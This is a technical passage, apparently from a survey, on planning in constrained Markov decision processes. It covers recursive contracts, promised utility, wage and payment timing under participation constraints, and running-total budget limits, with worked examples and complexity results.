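Economists had an approach to endless problems well before either of these algorithms. Marcet and Marimon (1994), in *Recursive Contracts*, replace the history with accumulated Lagrange multipliers. Let $\nu_t \ge 0$ be the multiplier on the participation constraint at step $t$. This constraint concerns all the participant's rewards from $t$ onwards, so $\nu_t$ adds to the weight of every one of them. Collecting the terms by date gives

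$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\Big[r_t + \nu_t \sum_{k \ge 0}\gamma^k g_{t+k}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\big[r_t + (\nu_0 + \dots + \nu_t)\,g_t\big].$$

The right-hand side has no future rewards inside the bracket. The planner only has to carry the accumulated weight $\lambda$ along with the state, and the value function satisfies

$$W(s,\lambda) = \min_{\nu \ge 0}\,\max_a \Big[r(s,a) + (\lambda+\nu)\,g(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s', \lambda+\nu)\Big].$$

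This is the same $\lambda$ that starts at 0 and rises during a run of the exact method's plan.

One of Marcet and Marimon's examples is a partnership whose members share risks and invest together, but can each leave and live on their own income. Whenever a member is about to leave, that member's weight rises permanently. If two members have logarithmic utility and equal weights, they split consumption equally. Raising one weight from 1 to 1.5 changes the split to 60:40, where it stays until a constraint binds again. Compensating a member over many periods takes less consumption than doing so all at once, because each extra unit in the same period adds less to the recipient's utility. In the driver example, the timing of the compensation makes no difference because the driver's rewards add up.

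The weight also makes time inconsistency easy to describe. At any later date, the planner would like to reset $\lambda$ to 0 and ignore its earlier commitments. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Marcet and Marimon (2019) describe the weight as a summary of previous commitments. The weight is more practical than a promised value because the planner knows that it starts at 0, but has to solve the problem to find the right initial promise.

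### Where the multipliers fall short

In the original driver example, with one round and no discounting, the expression to minimise at H is

$$1 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} + \max(1,\lambda).$$

Its minimum, at $\lambda = 1$, is 1.5, which is the company's correct value there. As with the overall constraint, though, the right weight doesn't determine the plan. "Always profitable" also satisfies the equation, even though it makes the driver leave. Messner and Pavoni (2004), in *On the Recursive Saddle Point Method*, found this problem in a simple example where the method gave the true value, but some of the policies it produced were suboptimal or infeasible.

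The problem arises on straight pieces of the trade-off curve, where every point on a piece has the same slope and therefore the same weight. *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* (Cole and Kubler, 2011) solves it by choosing between the ends of the piece by lottery and adding the result to the state. The exact method stores the result of its coin flip for the same reason.

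*The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability* (Marimon and Werner, 2021) extends the theory to value functions with kinks. The expression above has a kink at $\lambda = 1$, where its slope changes from −1/2 to 1/2. These slopes are the driver's onward values at H under "always profitable" and "always pleasant". The company can promise any value in between, and promising 0 gives the coin flip.

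A more serious problem arises if the planner can't randomise. The equation still gives 1.5 at H, but the company can then earn only 1 there while keeping the driver. Marcet and Marimon's equivalence result assumes convexity, which fails when the planner must choose one of a few separate actions. Shen, Kübler and Zhou (2026), in *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments*, show that the equation gives the value of a different problem, in which the planner may use lotteries. The order of the minimum and the maximum determines which lotteries are allowed.

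Take the earlier choice between a last ride worth −1 to the driver and 1 to the company, and one worth 1 to the driver and 0 to the company. With the minimum outside, the value is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max\{1-\lambda,\; \lambda\} = \tfrac12,$$

which is what the company earns if the driver has to accept before the draw. With the maximum outside, the company picks a ride first and the multiplier responds to it. The bad ride's value, $1-\lambda$, then falls without limit, and the good ride's value, $\lambda$, falls to 0. The company gets 0, as it does when the driver can refuse after the draw.

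Shen and colleagues work through an example in which the two versions and the plan without lotteries all differ. A principal pays an agent $c_1$ now and $c_2$ later, each between 0 and 1, at the lowest expected cost. The agent likes risk and requires $c_1^2 + \beta c_2^2 \ge 0.8$. With $\beta = 0.95$, the cheapest plans are:

| Lotteries allowed | Cheapest plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | pay 0.894 now | 0.894 |
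| only over later payments | pay 1 later with probability 0.842 | 0.842 |
| over current payments too | pay 1 now with probability 0.8 | 0.8 |

They consider the middle version, with the maximum outside, the right one for many economic applications. In a model of taxation, for example, the version with the minimum outside violates the household's budget constraint.

The equation may have more than one solution, so a method must also identify which one to use. *The Dual Approach to Recursive Optimization* (Pavoni, Sleet and Messner, 2016) gives conditions under which the multiplier version of the update is a contraction, so its fixed point is unique. Shen and colleagues instead prove that the correct value function is the largest solution within a certain class, and they find it by starting from a large function and iterating downwards, much as Gan and Mandal do with sets. To recover the lotteries,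 they repeatedly adjust the multipliers and set each action's probability to the weighted share of rounds in which it was best. They prove that this converges, but leave large-scale use to further research.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Cut-off | Value-set iteration | Recursive contracts with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's loss | at most $\varepsilon$ | at most $\varepsilon$ | none in theory, some numerical error |
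| Constraints | met exactly | exceeded by at most $\delta$ | met in theory, some numerical error |
| Proven speed | polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ | convergence only |
| Discount factors | may differ | one for reward and cost | one for both parties |
| Several constraints | not directly | yes, with exponential growth | yes, with one multiplier each |

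For a finite MDP with one participant, the cut-off method has the strongest guarantee. Recursive contracts are more useful in economic models with continuous quantities such as capital, where convexity often makes lotteries unnecessary.

The cut-off method also appears to solve Gan and Mandal's problem, although their paper cites neither of the 2022 papers on participation constraints. The planner can build the limits into the participant's rewards in the same way as an outside option, now with discounting:

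$$g(s,a) = -c(s,a) + \theta(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\theta(s').$$

This gives $V_g^\pi(h) = \theta(s_t) - V_c^\pi(h)$, so the onward cost is within its limit exactly when the participation constraint holds.

Zhang and colleagues assume that some policy meets the constraint after every history. Gan and Mandal's model has no "end" action to guarantee this, so some states may have no feasible continuation. For example, if every action from state D onward costs 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the onward cost at D is 10, so no policy can meet a limit of 2 there. Another state might have only one action, which leads to D with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state with no further costs. Its expected onward cost is only 0.9, but it still has to be avoided because the process might reach D.

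The planner can remove such states before applying the cut-off method:

1. Find the participant's best policy, and delete every state where even this policy's onward value is negative.
2. Delete every action that could lead to a deleted state, and every state that has no actions left.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

Each pass solves an ordinary MDP. Every pass except the last deletes at least one state, so there are at most $n+1$ passes for $n$ states. If the initial state is deleted, no feasible policy exists. Otherwise, the participant's best policy is feasible from every remaining state, which is the only condition the cut-off method requires. The method then finds a policy that never exceeds a limit and is within $\varepsilon$ of the best such policy, in time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For one cost function, this guarantee is stronger than Gan and Mandal's, and the procedure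 also determines whether a feasible policy exists. Their algorithm can return a policy that slightly exceeds the limits even when no policy meets them exactly.

The argument fails with two or more cost functions, because there may be no single policy to switch to after step $T$. For a robot with limits on both energy use and collision risk, the policy that uses the least energy may take the riskiest route. Switching to it would make the energy limit easier to meet but could break the collision-risk limit. Value-set iteration doesn't need such a policy, so it still works if the grid is small enough to handle.

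## Carrying out the plan and keeping its promises

An optimal plan may be too large to write down, but the planner can compute each action when it is needed. To do this, the planner only has to keep a short record of what it has promised the participant from that point on.

### Running the plan with a promised value

In *Planning with Participation Constraints*, the record is a single number $u$, the promised value. It starts as the participant's value at the highest point of the initial state's trade-off curve. In each state, the planner then does the following:

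1. Find the point for $u$ on the state's curve as it was before the cut at 0. This point lies on a straight piece, so it is a mixture of the piece's two ends.
2. Draw one of the two ends, with probabilities that give the participant $u$ on average.
3. Take the action that produced this end, and subtract the action's immediate rewards. The result is a turning point of the merged curve for that action.
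4. Observe the next state. While merging, the planner stored the point on each next state's curve that went into each turning point. The participant's value at the stored point for the new state becomes the new $u$.

Induction backwards from the last step shows that the participant's onward value is always exactly $u$, and that the planner gets the best value the curve allows for $u$.

In the merging example, an action leads to state A with probability 1/4 and to state B with probability 3/4. Suppose the participant must get 1 after the action. The neighbouring turning points are 0.5 and 1.25, and the planner draws 0.5 with probability 1/3 and 1.25 with probability 2/3. The new promise in A is 2 in both cases. The new promise in B is 0 if the planner drew 0.5 and 1 if it drew 1.25, so it averages 2/3, as in the division found earlier.

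In the driver example, the driver is promised 1/4 at the start. The stored points turn this into a promise of 1/2 at E and 0 at H. At E, the easy ride gives the driver 1/2, so the promise at J is 0 and the company assigns the profitable ride. At H, the promise of 0 lies halfway between the endpoints $(-\tfrac12, 2)$ and $(\tfrac12, 1)$. The company picks one with a fair coin and assigns the hard ride. Subtracting that ride's rewards leaves $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$, so the promise at J is 0 or 1, and 1/2 on average.

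### Why one number can replace the history

Suppose two histories end in the same state with the same promised value, but the plan continues differently after each. Either continuation is feasible after either history, because what can happen next depends only on the state. Both continuations give the participant the same value from then on, so replacing one with the other leaves every earlier participation constraint unchanged. If one continuation is better for the planner, the planner can use it after both histories. Some optimal plan therefore depends only on the state and the promised value.

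Economists call this number promised utility. Spear and Srivastava introduced it in 1987 for repeated contracts in which an employer can't observe effort. *Optimal Insurance with Limited Commitment in a Finite Horizon* (2018) uses it for a principal who takes over a person's random income and pays for their consumption in return. The principal's best value depends on the time, the current income and the promised utility. A promise-keeping constraint requires the plan to deliver that utility, and a participation constraint applies at every later moment.

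Promised utility can also turn a condition on one final payment into a condition on every moment before it. In *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026), the agent receives a single payment at the end, which can't be negative. This is equivalent to requiring that the agent's promised utility never fall below 0, because a payment that is never negative can't have a negative value in advance, and at the end the promised utility equals the payment.

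### A direction as memory, and a missing coin

The exact polynomial-time method doesn't store whole curves, so the planner can't look up an arbitrary promise. Instead, the planner keeps track of the weight $\lambda$ on the participant's value, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a direction. When a constraint binds and the planner draws one end of the piece of the curve that crosses 0, $\lambda$ increases to a level at which that end is the best point.

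Their paper also gives a decoding rule that reconstructs the weight from the history. Wherever a constraint was binding, the weight becomes the left end's if the left end's action followed, and the right end's otherwise.

This fails at H, where only one action is available. Both ends therefore have the same action, and the rule always adopts the left end's weight. That weight is just below 1, so the company assigns the profitable ride to every driver who comes from H. Drivers who know this have an onward value of −1/2 at H and leave, so the company earns 0.5 instead of 1.25.

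The planner therefore has to store the result of the coin flip separately. Zhang and colleagues mention that the rule can also update the weight as the process unfolds. This works if the update uses the result of the flip and not the action. The same problem can arise in states with several actions, when both ends of the piece come from the same action. The error affects only the decoding rule, since the algorithm still finds the right value and pair of ends.

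### A target pair as memory

In Gan and Mandal's method, the planner stores a pair of numbers, the expected reward and cost that the plan still has to deliver. In each state, a step called "Expand" splits the pair into a probability for each action and a new pair for each combination of action and next state. The planner draws an action, observes the next state and adopts the pair for that action and state. If the planner always chooses the split by the same rule, the history alone determines the current pair.

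The next table shows the three kinds of memory in the driver example, without discounting. Each target pair lists the company's value first, then the driver's.

| Memory | Start | At H | At J after H | Where the company draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised value | 1/4 | 0 | 0 or 1 | at H |
| Weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 0 | just below or just above 1 | at H |
| Target pair | (1.25, 1/4) | (1.5, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | at J |

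Gan and Mandal's rounded sets are approximate, so they include some target pairs that no policy can achieve exactly. If a target is 0.05 too high and the planner splits it exactly, the whole excess passes to the next step, where dividing by the discount factor makes it larger. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the excess is $0.05/0.9^k$ after $k$ steps. After 51 steps it exceeds 10, which is more than any policy can deliver when rewards are at most 1. The planner therefore keeps every new target inside the computed sets and allows a small error at each step.

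### When to flip the coin and when to reveal it

All three kinds of memory lead to the same rides with the same probabilities. It doesn't matter whether the company flips the coin at H or at J, as long as the driver can't see the result before the hard ride.

If the company reveals the result at H, the half of the drivers there who are due the profitable ride leave. The others take the hard ride and then the pleasant one, which earns the company 1. The plan is then worth

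$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1\right) + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 0.75.$$

The company would do better to promise the pleasant ride to everyone at H, which earns 1.0.

Revealing the result after the hard ride does no harm. This holds in general, because every stored point lies on a curve that the planner has already cut at 0. The promises in the next states therefore can't be negative for the participant, although an end of the current state's uncut curve can be. A planner who can't keep a draw secret should wait to make it until the hard step is over, and carry the average promise of 1/2 until then.

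### How wages carry a promise

In wage contracts, the current wage can serve as the memory. In *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, Thomas and Worrall (2007) consider a risk-neutral firm and a risk-averse worker. The worker can't save or borrow, so only the firm can smooth the worker's income. Each period, both sides observe the state of the economy, and either can then leave for an outside option whose value depends on that state.

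Each state $s$ has a lowest wage $\underline{w}_s$ and a highest wage $\overline{w}_s$. If the contract continues, the next wage in the best contract is

$$w_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \underline{w}_s & \text{if } w_t < \underline{w}_s, \\ w_t & \text{if } \underline{w}_s \le w_t \le \overline{w}_s, \\ \overline{w}_s & \text{if } w_t > \overline{w}_s, \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the new state. Suppose the interval is 8 to 11 in bad years and 12 to 16 in good years. A worker hired at 8 in a bad year gets 12 in the next good year and 11 in the bad year after that. Someone newly hired in that second bad year may get only 8, for the same work in the same conditions. The difference is what remains of the promise that kept the first worker during the good year.

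The rule follows from a small adjustment to the contract. Suppose the wage falls from $w_t$ to a lower $w_{t+1}$ in some state that has probability $p$, although the firm has no wish to leave there. The firm could raise $w_{t+1}$ by a small amount $\Delta$ and cut today's wage by just enough to leave the worker's total utility unchanged. If $u'$ is the worker's marginal utility and $\beta$ the discount factor, the firm gains

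$$p\beta\Delta\left(\frac{u'(w_{t+1})}{u'(w_t)} - 1\right).$$

This is positive, because an extra unit of pay is worth more to the worker when the wage is low. With logarithmic utility and a wage that falls from 12 to 10, the firm gains 20% of the raise's expected discounted cost. The adjustment also makes the worker less likely to leave in the next period. The original contract was therefore not the best one, and under the best contract wages fall only when the firm would otherwise leave.

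Raising the current wage and lowering the next period's wage would smooth a rising wage, but the lower wage next period could make the worker leave. Wages therefore rise only when the worker's participation constraint binds. In each state, a higher promised utility goes with a higher current wage, so the wage can stand in for the promise.

The lowest wage $\underline{w}_s$ is the first wage in the best contract that gives the worker exactly the value of leaving. The firm might be able to pay less and still keep the worker by promising more later, but this would make income less steady than necessary. For this reason, contract wages in Thomas and Worrall's 1988 paper vary less than market wages.

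If the firm can commit and only the worker can leave, the wage has no upper limit, so it never falls. The weight $\lambda$ in the exact method also never falls, for the same reason. Thomas and Worrall's survey finds that the evidence generally supports this one-sided version. Kocherlakota's 1996 work on risk sharing covers the two-sided case, in which people insure each other and any of them may leave.

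### Why payment tends to come late

A payment at the end counts towards the participant's onward value before every step, while a payment at the beginning gives no reason to stay afterwards. If both sides discount equally and the participant doesn't mind waiting, the planner can therefore postpone payments without breaking a participation constraint.

*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) considers an agent who can break the current agreement. It proves that every efficient agreement the agent has no incentive to break eventually reaches a phase that is as good for the agent as any such agreement can be. The planner can take a larger share only before that phase.

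One of Ray's examples is an employee who can take the wage and then not work. To put numbers on it, suppose $h$ hours produce $h$ units of output and cost the employee $h^2/2$ in effort. The discount factor is 1/2, and an employee who shirks gets 0.16 per period afterwards. If no wage may be below the cost of the effort, the best arrangement for the employer is as follows:

| Period | Hours | Wage | Employee's gain | Employer's profit |
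|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 3 onwards | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 |

The employee works in the first period to earn later wages. From the third period on, the employee receives the whole output as wages and works to keep them. By then, the employer has already taken its profit.

Late payment can also act as a deposit. In *Dynamic Reward Design*, Liu (2026) studies a principal who can see whether an agent works but not what the work costs the agent that day. Payments can't be negative, so the principal can't ask for a deposit in cash. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the work is worth 1.2 to the principal. If there is only one day, the best wage is 0.6, and the agent works 60% of the time. If there are two, the principal can hold back the 0.6 earned on the first day and pay 1.1 in total if the agent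 also works on the second. An agent who worked on the first day then always works on the second, although the principal adds only 0.5 for that day.

Under certain conditions on the costs, Liu finds that the best scheme lets the agent choose when to start and then requires work in every period until the end. In an example with three periods, the principal pays 4.82 for working in all three, 2.76 for the last two, 1.14 for the last one, and nothing for any other pattern. The principal earns 1.01, compared with 0.75 from offering the best single-period wage each time. Uber's bonuses for consecutive trips have a similar form, since drivers get the bonus with the last trip and lose it if they reject a trip.

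In practice, workers don't all leave at the same threshold. *The Collapse of Human Capital Ladders in Recessions* (2026) models a firm that can raise the probability that a worker stays but can't guarantee it. Wages still rise over time, because later pay helps retain the worker. They rise faster when the firm makes more profit from the worker and when retention responds more strongly to pay.

### Repaying without a coin

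In a long relationship, postponing compensation can also remove the need to randomise. In the repeated driver example, each round counts 0.8 times as much as the one before. After a hard ride in the first round, the driver is owed 1/2 at J. The original plan provides 1/3 of this through later rounds and the rest through a 1/6 chance of the pleasant ride.

The company could instead treat the 1/2 as a debt. If it assigns the profitable ride, it carries the whole debt into the next round, where the debt must grow to $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ to be worth the same to the driver. The debt grows by 25% in each round until the company assigns the pleasant ride, which reduces it by 1.

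| Round | Debt at J | Last ride |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | profitable |
| 2 | 0.625 | profitable |
| 3 | 0.781 | profitable |
| 4 | 0.977 | profitable |
| 5 | 1.221 | profitable |
| 6 | 1.526 | pleasant |

The company waits until the debt is at least 4/3, because 1/3 must remain after the pleasant ride to cover what later rounds are worth to the driver under any feasible plan. Meanwhile, the debt works like Liu's deposit. A driver who draws another hard ride in the second round has an onward value of $-\tfrac12 + 0.625 = 0.125$, so the driver stays without further compensation. The company still expects about 7.08, the same as with the coin, because the two sides' values always add up to the same total.

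### Promises to someone who chooses the actions

The same kind of memory works when the other party chooses the actions. In Bernasconi and colleagues' "promise-form" schemes, a sender advises a farsighted receiver. The sender bases each recommendation on the current state, the sender's own information and a promise, which is a lower bound on the receiver's future reward. A rule then sets the next promise from the recommended action and the next state. The sender can reconstruct the current promise by starting at 0 and applying this rule at each step of the history.

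A scheme is honest if the expected immediate reward plus the expected next promise is at least the current promise. When the scheme is honest, the receiver can use the promise in place of all later rewards. The sender therefore only has to compare one step of obeying with the value of disobeying to check whether the receiver will follow a recommendation.

Small breaches of honesty add up. If each step falls short of its promise by at most $\eta$, the receiver can lose up to $k\eta$ over the $k$ remaining steps. The algorithm therefore needs a finer grid of promises for longer processes. For ten steps and a total tolerance of 0.1, the grid spacing is 0.005, which gives about 2,000 possible promises in each state.

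Bollini and colleagues define the promise as the agent's exact expected utility, rather than a lower bound on it, because the principal can't see the agent's actions. An agent who secretly ignores a recommendation may still collect later payments, so the principal has to know exactly what those payments are worth.

### Whether the planner keeps its word

Once the hard ride is over, the company can gain 1/2 on average by skipping the coin flip. A driver who suspects it will do so needs a larger promise. If the driver believes that the company will keep its word with probability $\tau$, the driver's onward value at H is $-\tfrac12 + \tau q$, so $q$ must be at least $1/(2\tau)$. At $\tau = 0.8$, even an honest company has to set $q = 0.625$, and its value falls from 1.25 to about 1.19. If $\tau$ is below 1/2, no promise is large enough.

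Repetition can make the promise credible. Suppose the driver in the repeated example would notice a broken promise and never believe another. After a broken promise, the driver would leave at the next hard ride, and each new round would be worth only about 0.83 to the company. Breaking a promise of a pleasant ride therefore gives the company 1 now and $0.8 \times 0.83$ later, or about 1.67 in total, while keeping it gives nothing now but about 5.67 later. The company does better by keeping its promise whenever a round counts at least half as much as the one before.

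The coin makes this harder to enforce. The driver gets the profitable ride five times out of six even if the company is honest, so a driver can't tell from one disappointing ride whether the company cheated. To detect cheating, drivers would have to compare many rides or be able to check the draw. The debt plan avoids this problem because everyone can see that the pleasant ride is due in round 6.

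Late payment makes the participant more reliable, but it gives the planner more to gain by defaulting. In the employment example, the employer earns nothing from the third period onwards. If it could dismiss the employee then and hire someone new on the original terms, it would expect to earn 0.57. Ray notes that the drop in profit raises doubts about whether the employer will keep to the arrangement.

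The best plan can also include replacing people. *A Dynamic Principal Agent Problem with One-sided Commitment* (2022) finds that a principal who can rehire typically does better by letting an agent quit than by paying enough to prevent it. The principal may prefer an agent who can quit to one who is bound to stay, because someone cheaper may be available later. In the driver example, the "end" action would then give the company the value of a replacement. Keeping the driver at H is worth 1.5, so the company should let the driver go if a replacement is worth more.

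### Leaving room for error

Optimal plans are sensitive to mistakes about the participant's rewards, because they give the participant exactly 0 wherever a constraint binds. Requiring a margin above 0 protects against such mistakes. The earlier margin of 0.1 at H lowered the company's value to 1.2. But a driver who comes from E also has an onward value of exactly 0 at J, and leaves if the profitable ride is even slightly unpleasant. To have a margin of 0.1 there too, the company has to assign the pleasant ride with probability 0.1 after E, which lowers its value to 1.15. This works only if the driver decides whether to stay before seeing which ride the company has drawn.

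The right margin depends on how much of the process remains. If each reward estimate may be wrong by up to $\eta$, the onward value over $k$ steps may be wrong by up to $k\eta$, so early states need a larger margin than late ones. The "end" action must remain available with no margin, because it always gives the participant exactly 0. The onward value therefore has to be either 0 or at least the margin. Zhang and colleagues' method for several allowed intervals can handle this gap if the planner announces its coin flips.

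Full protection isn't always worth the cost. Suppose the driver's loss from the hard ride is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the company repays $q$, a fraction $q$ of drivers stay at H, and the company earns $2-q$ from each. Its average earnings per driver at H, $q(2-q)$, are highest at $q = 1$, so it should keep everyone. If the hard ride earned the company nothing, the average would be $q(1-q)$, and the best plan would let half of those drivers leave.

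The participant may also misjudge how the process works. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* studies an agent who chooses actions using the wrong transition probabilities. The principal knows the true ones and looks for the cheapest payments that still persuade the agent. Suppose the agent needs an expected payment of 1/2 and believes that an outcome has probability 1/2 when its true probability is 1/10. The principal can promise to pay 1 if that outcome occurs, at an expected cost of 1/10.

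The paper's simulations show the same pattern on average over 20 random problems with five states and three steps. When the two sides' models differed, the principal promised more but paid less, and the agent expected more than it received. The measure of promised payments counts every payment in the schedule, including those for outcomes that rarely occur.

To predict whether someone will leave, the planner has to evaluate the participation constraint using that person's beliefs. Even if the plan satisfies the constraint under those beliefs, an overoptimistic participant may be worse off staying than leaving. If the constraint is meant to protect participants, it must also hold under the true probabilities.

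A principal who doesn't know the agent's model can learn it by repeating the process. In the paper's method, the principal starts with a list of possible models, draws one at random according to their current probabilities, and offers the contract that would be best if that model were right. The principal then updates the probabilities using the agent's choices. In the driver example, the company learns much less from each attempt, because when a driver stays at H, it learns only that the promise was large enough. It finds out that a promise is too small only when a driver leaves.

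## Hard limits on cost actually incurred

The promised value records the value that the plan must still deliver. To limit cost already incurred, such as the fuel a car has burned, the planner needs to record the total so far instead. The running-total constraint requires this total to stay within a budget $B$ at every moment, with certainty.

### Adding the cost so far to the state

McMahan and Zhu show with a two-step example that a memoryless policy can miss all the available reward under this constraint. The budget is 10, and the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, whatever the planner does. In the second step, the planner can do nothing or collect a reward of $x$ at a cost of 10.

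A planner who remembers the first cost collects the reward only if that cost was 0. This earns $x/2$ on average, and the total cost is always 10. A planner who doesn't remember it earns 0, however large $x$ is, because collecting the reward with any positive probability could bring the total to 20.

Under an overall constraint with the same limit, a memoryless planner can collect the reward half the time. It also earns $x/2$ at an expected cost of 10, but one run in four costs 20. Tightening the overall limit removes the chance of a total cost of 20 only when the limit falls to 5, and the planner then has to give up the reward altogether.

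The planner doesn't need the full history, because the cost so far, $\bar c$, is enough. McMahan and Zhu add it to the state and solve the result as an ordinary MDP:

1. Start with the pair $(s_0, 0)$.
2. In each pair $(s, \bar c)$, allow an action only if every cost it might produce keeps the total within $B$.
3. Add every pair $(s', \bar c + c)$ that an allowed action can lead to, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last time step.
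4. Work backwards through these pairs to find the best action in each. A pair with no allowed action is worth $-\infty$, so the planner avoids it.

The last rule matters because an action can be within budget now and still lead to a dead end, such as a town where every road out needs more fuel than the car has left. Dead ends can't occur if every state has a zero-cost action.

Under a hard limit, the planner never needs to randomise. If a randomised policy is certain to stay within the budget, so is each action it might draw, and the planner can take the best of them. Under overall and participation constraints, the planner may need to randomise, because these constraints apply to averages, and an action that satisfies the constraint can make up for one that violates it.

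Ending the process when the budget runs out does not enforce the constraint. McMahan and Zhu point out that the planner in such models keeps the reward it has already collected, so it gains by overspending on its last action.

A planner can also track the cost so far without imposing a hard limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) does this for a constraint on a long-run average by adding the accumulated violation $z$ to the state. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues gives a reward of $-\infty$ once the budget is exceeded. Yu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty $\Phi(z') - \Phi(z)$ from the reward whenever $z$ changes to $z'$, where $\Phi$ is 0 for negative $z$, then curves upwards and eventually becomes linear. Over a whole run, these penalties add up to $\Phi$ of the final violation, so the planner can exceed the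 limit for a while and make up for it later. The algorithm learns the transition probabilities as it runs, and its total violation after $T$ steps grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards 0, but the method doesn't guarantee that the limit holds at any particular step.

### When the budget makes planning hard

The size of the enlarged problem depends on how many different totals can occur. If a car has a 50-litre tank, never refuels and measures fuel in tenths of a litre, there are at most 501 possible totals. If the costs are arbitrary numbers, each choice can double the number of totals, so thirty choices can produce over a billion. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, the exact method took about a minute with 15 steps.

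No method avoids this growth in every case unless P = NP, because the knapsack problem is a special case. It has a single state and one step per item, and taking an item earns its value and adds its size to the total cost. Randomising made the earlier knapsack problems easy, but it doesn't help here because the limit applies to every run. In the earlier example with a bag of size 10, the best randomised plan adds a small item to the large one with probability 4/5, so the bag is overfull in 80% of runs. If the plan tracks the running total and keeps it within the limit, the best choice is to take the two small items.

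With two budgets, it can be NP-hard to find any feasible plan. McMahan and Zhu show this with the Partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the planner charges the next number to one of two budgets, each equal to half of the total. The list 3, 4, 5, 6 has a feasible plan, with 3 + 6 charged to one budget and 4 + 5 to the other, but the list 3, 4, 5, 8 has none. Since a planner must find a feasible plan before it can find a good one, guaranteeing any fraction of the best value is also NP-hard.

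McMahan and Zhu therefore allow the plan to exceed the budget slightly. To permit an excess of $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, the planner rounds the recorded cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/T$ at every step. Rounding down never makes the recorded cost too high, so every plan that meets the true budget remains available, and the result is at least as good as the best of them. Each rounding lowers the recorded cost by at most $\varepsilon/T$, so the plan exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$. For a 50-litre tank, 100 stretches of road and a tolerance of 1 litre, the planner needs about 5,000 fuel levels if the car never refuels. The method takes polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and no single cost is far larger than both the budget and the size of the problem.

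A planner who can't exceed $B$ at all can run the same method with a budget of $B - \varepsilon$. This guarantees only the best value for the smaller budget, which can be much lower than the best value for $B$. For instance, if the only worthwhile action costs exactly $B$, any reduction in the budget lowers the value to 0. Such cases seem to be rare in random problems. In tests with up to 50 steps and a tolerance of 10%, the strict and relaxed versions achieved nearly the same value, even in the worst of ten trials. With 100 steps, the relaxed version took about two seconds.

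### Meeting one budget exactly

With a single budget, the planner can meet the limit exactly and still come close to the best value. McMahan's 2024 algorithm for deterministic policies, described earlier for an overall constraint, also covers running totals. It works backwards with the budget that the plan must still have available in state $s$:

$$R(s) = c(s,a) + \max\Big\{0,\ \max_{s'} R(s')\Big\},$$

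where the inner maximum covers every state that might come next. The 0 prevents a later gain from paying for an earlier shortage. A cost of 3 followed by a gain of 4 needs a budget of 3. In the opposite order, the gain comes first and the plan needs −1, which means it would work even if the budget were already overspent by 1.

The algorithm then minimises $R$ for each demanded reward, as it did with expected cost. The resulting policy stays within the budget and earns at least the best deterministic value minus $\varepsilon$. A planner that keeps a running total gains nothing by randomising, so the policy's value is also close to the best that any policy can achieve.

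The guarantee requires a single budget, which excludes the Partition construction. The rewards must also be polynomially bounded in size or, for the version that guarantees a fraction of the best value, nonnegative. Without a bound, one could multiply all the values in a knapsack problem by a number so large that only an optimal plan would be within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

This is compatible with the earlier hardness results. For one budget, those results show only that the exact optimum is hard to find, and the result that rules out every approximation requires a second budget.

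*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) handles several constraints, again by allowing a small excess. Its algorithm matches the best value and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. The constraints can be of different kinds, as in the paper's example of a vehicle with a running limit on fuel, a limit on expected carbon dioxide emissions and a limit on the probability of excessive wear. *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) extends limits on running totals to games. Finding a feasible policy in these games is NP-hard even with two players whose interests are directly opposed, but approximate equilibria take polynomial time to compute.

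### Looking back and looking forward

A planner updates a running total by adding the cost it has just observed. To update a promised value, it has to choose a promise for each possible next state, and it can offer more in one state in return for less in another. The planner can't divide up the remaining budget, $B - \bar c$, in this way, because every possible next state receives whatever is left.

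McMahan's 2024 algorithm tracks the future reward still required instead of the cost so far, even when the constraint is a running total. The constraint therefore doesn't fully determine what kind of memory a planner uses. But the budget still limits the cost already incurred, so it leads to different plans than a participation constraint does.

A loss of 3 followed by a gain of 4 meets a participation constraint but breaks a running-total constraint with a budget of 0, and the opposite order meets only the running-total constraint. Changing the budget doesn't turn one constraint into the other. In the driver example, a budget of 1/2 or more for the driver's losses so far allows the hard ride, and the company can then always choose the profitable ride at J. This plan is worth 1.5 if the driver has to stay and 0.5 if the driver can leave. With a budget of at least 0 but less than 1/2, the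 company has to choose "end" at H and earns 0.5. No budget leads to the plan worth 1.25, because neither ride at J adds to the driver's losses, so the running total doesn't affect the company's choice there.

### Limits on the current state

Many safety requirements concern the current state rather than a sum of costs. For example, a drone must stay above a minimum height at every moment. Such limits are common in safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from experience instead of computing it from known probabilities.

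A single-step limit is easy to impose if every state has at least one permitted action and a step's cost depends only on the state and action. The planner deletes the forbidden actions and solves the remaining MDP. It has to look ahead to meet the limit only if permitted actions can lead to states where every action breaks it.

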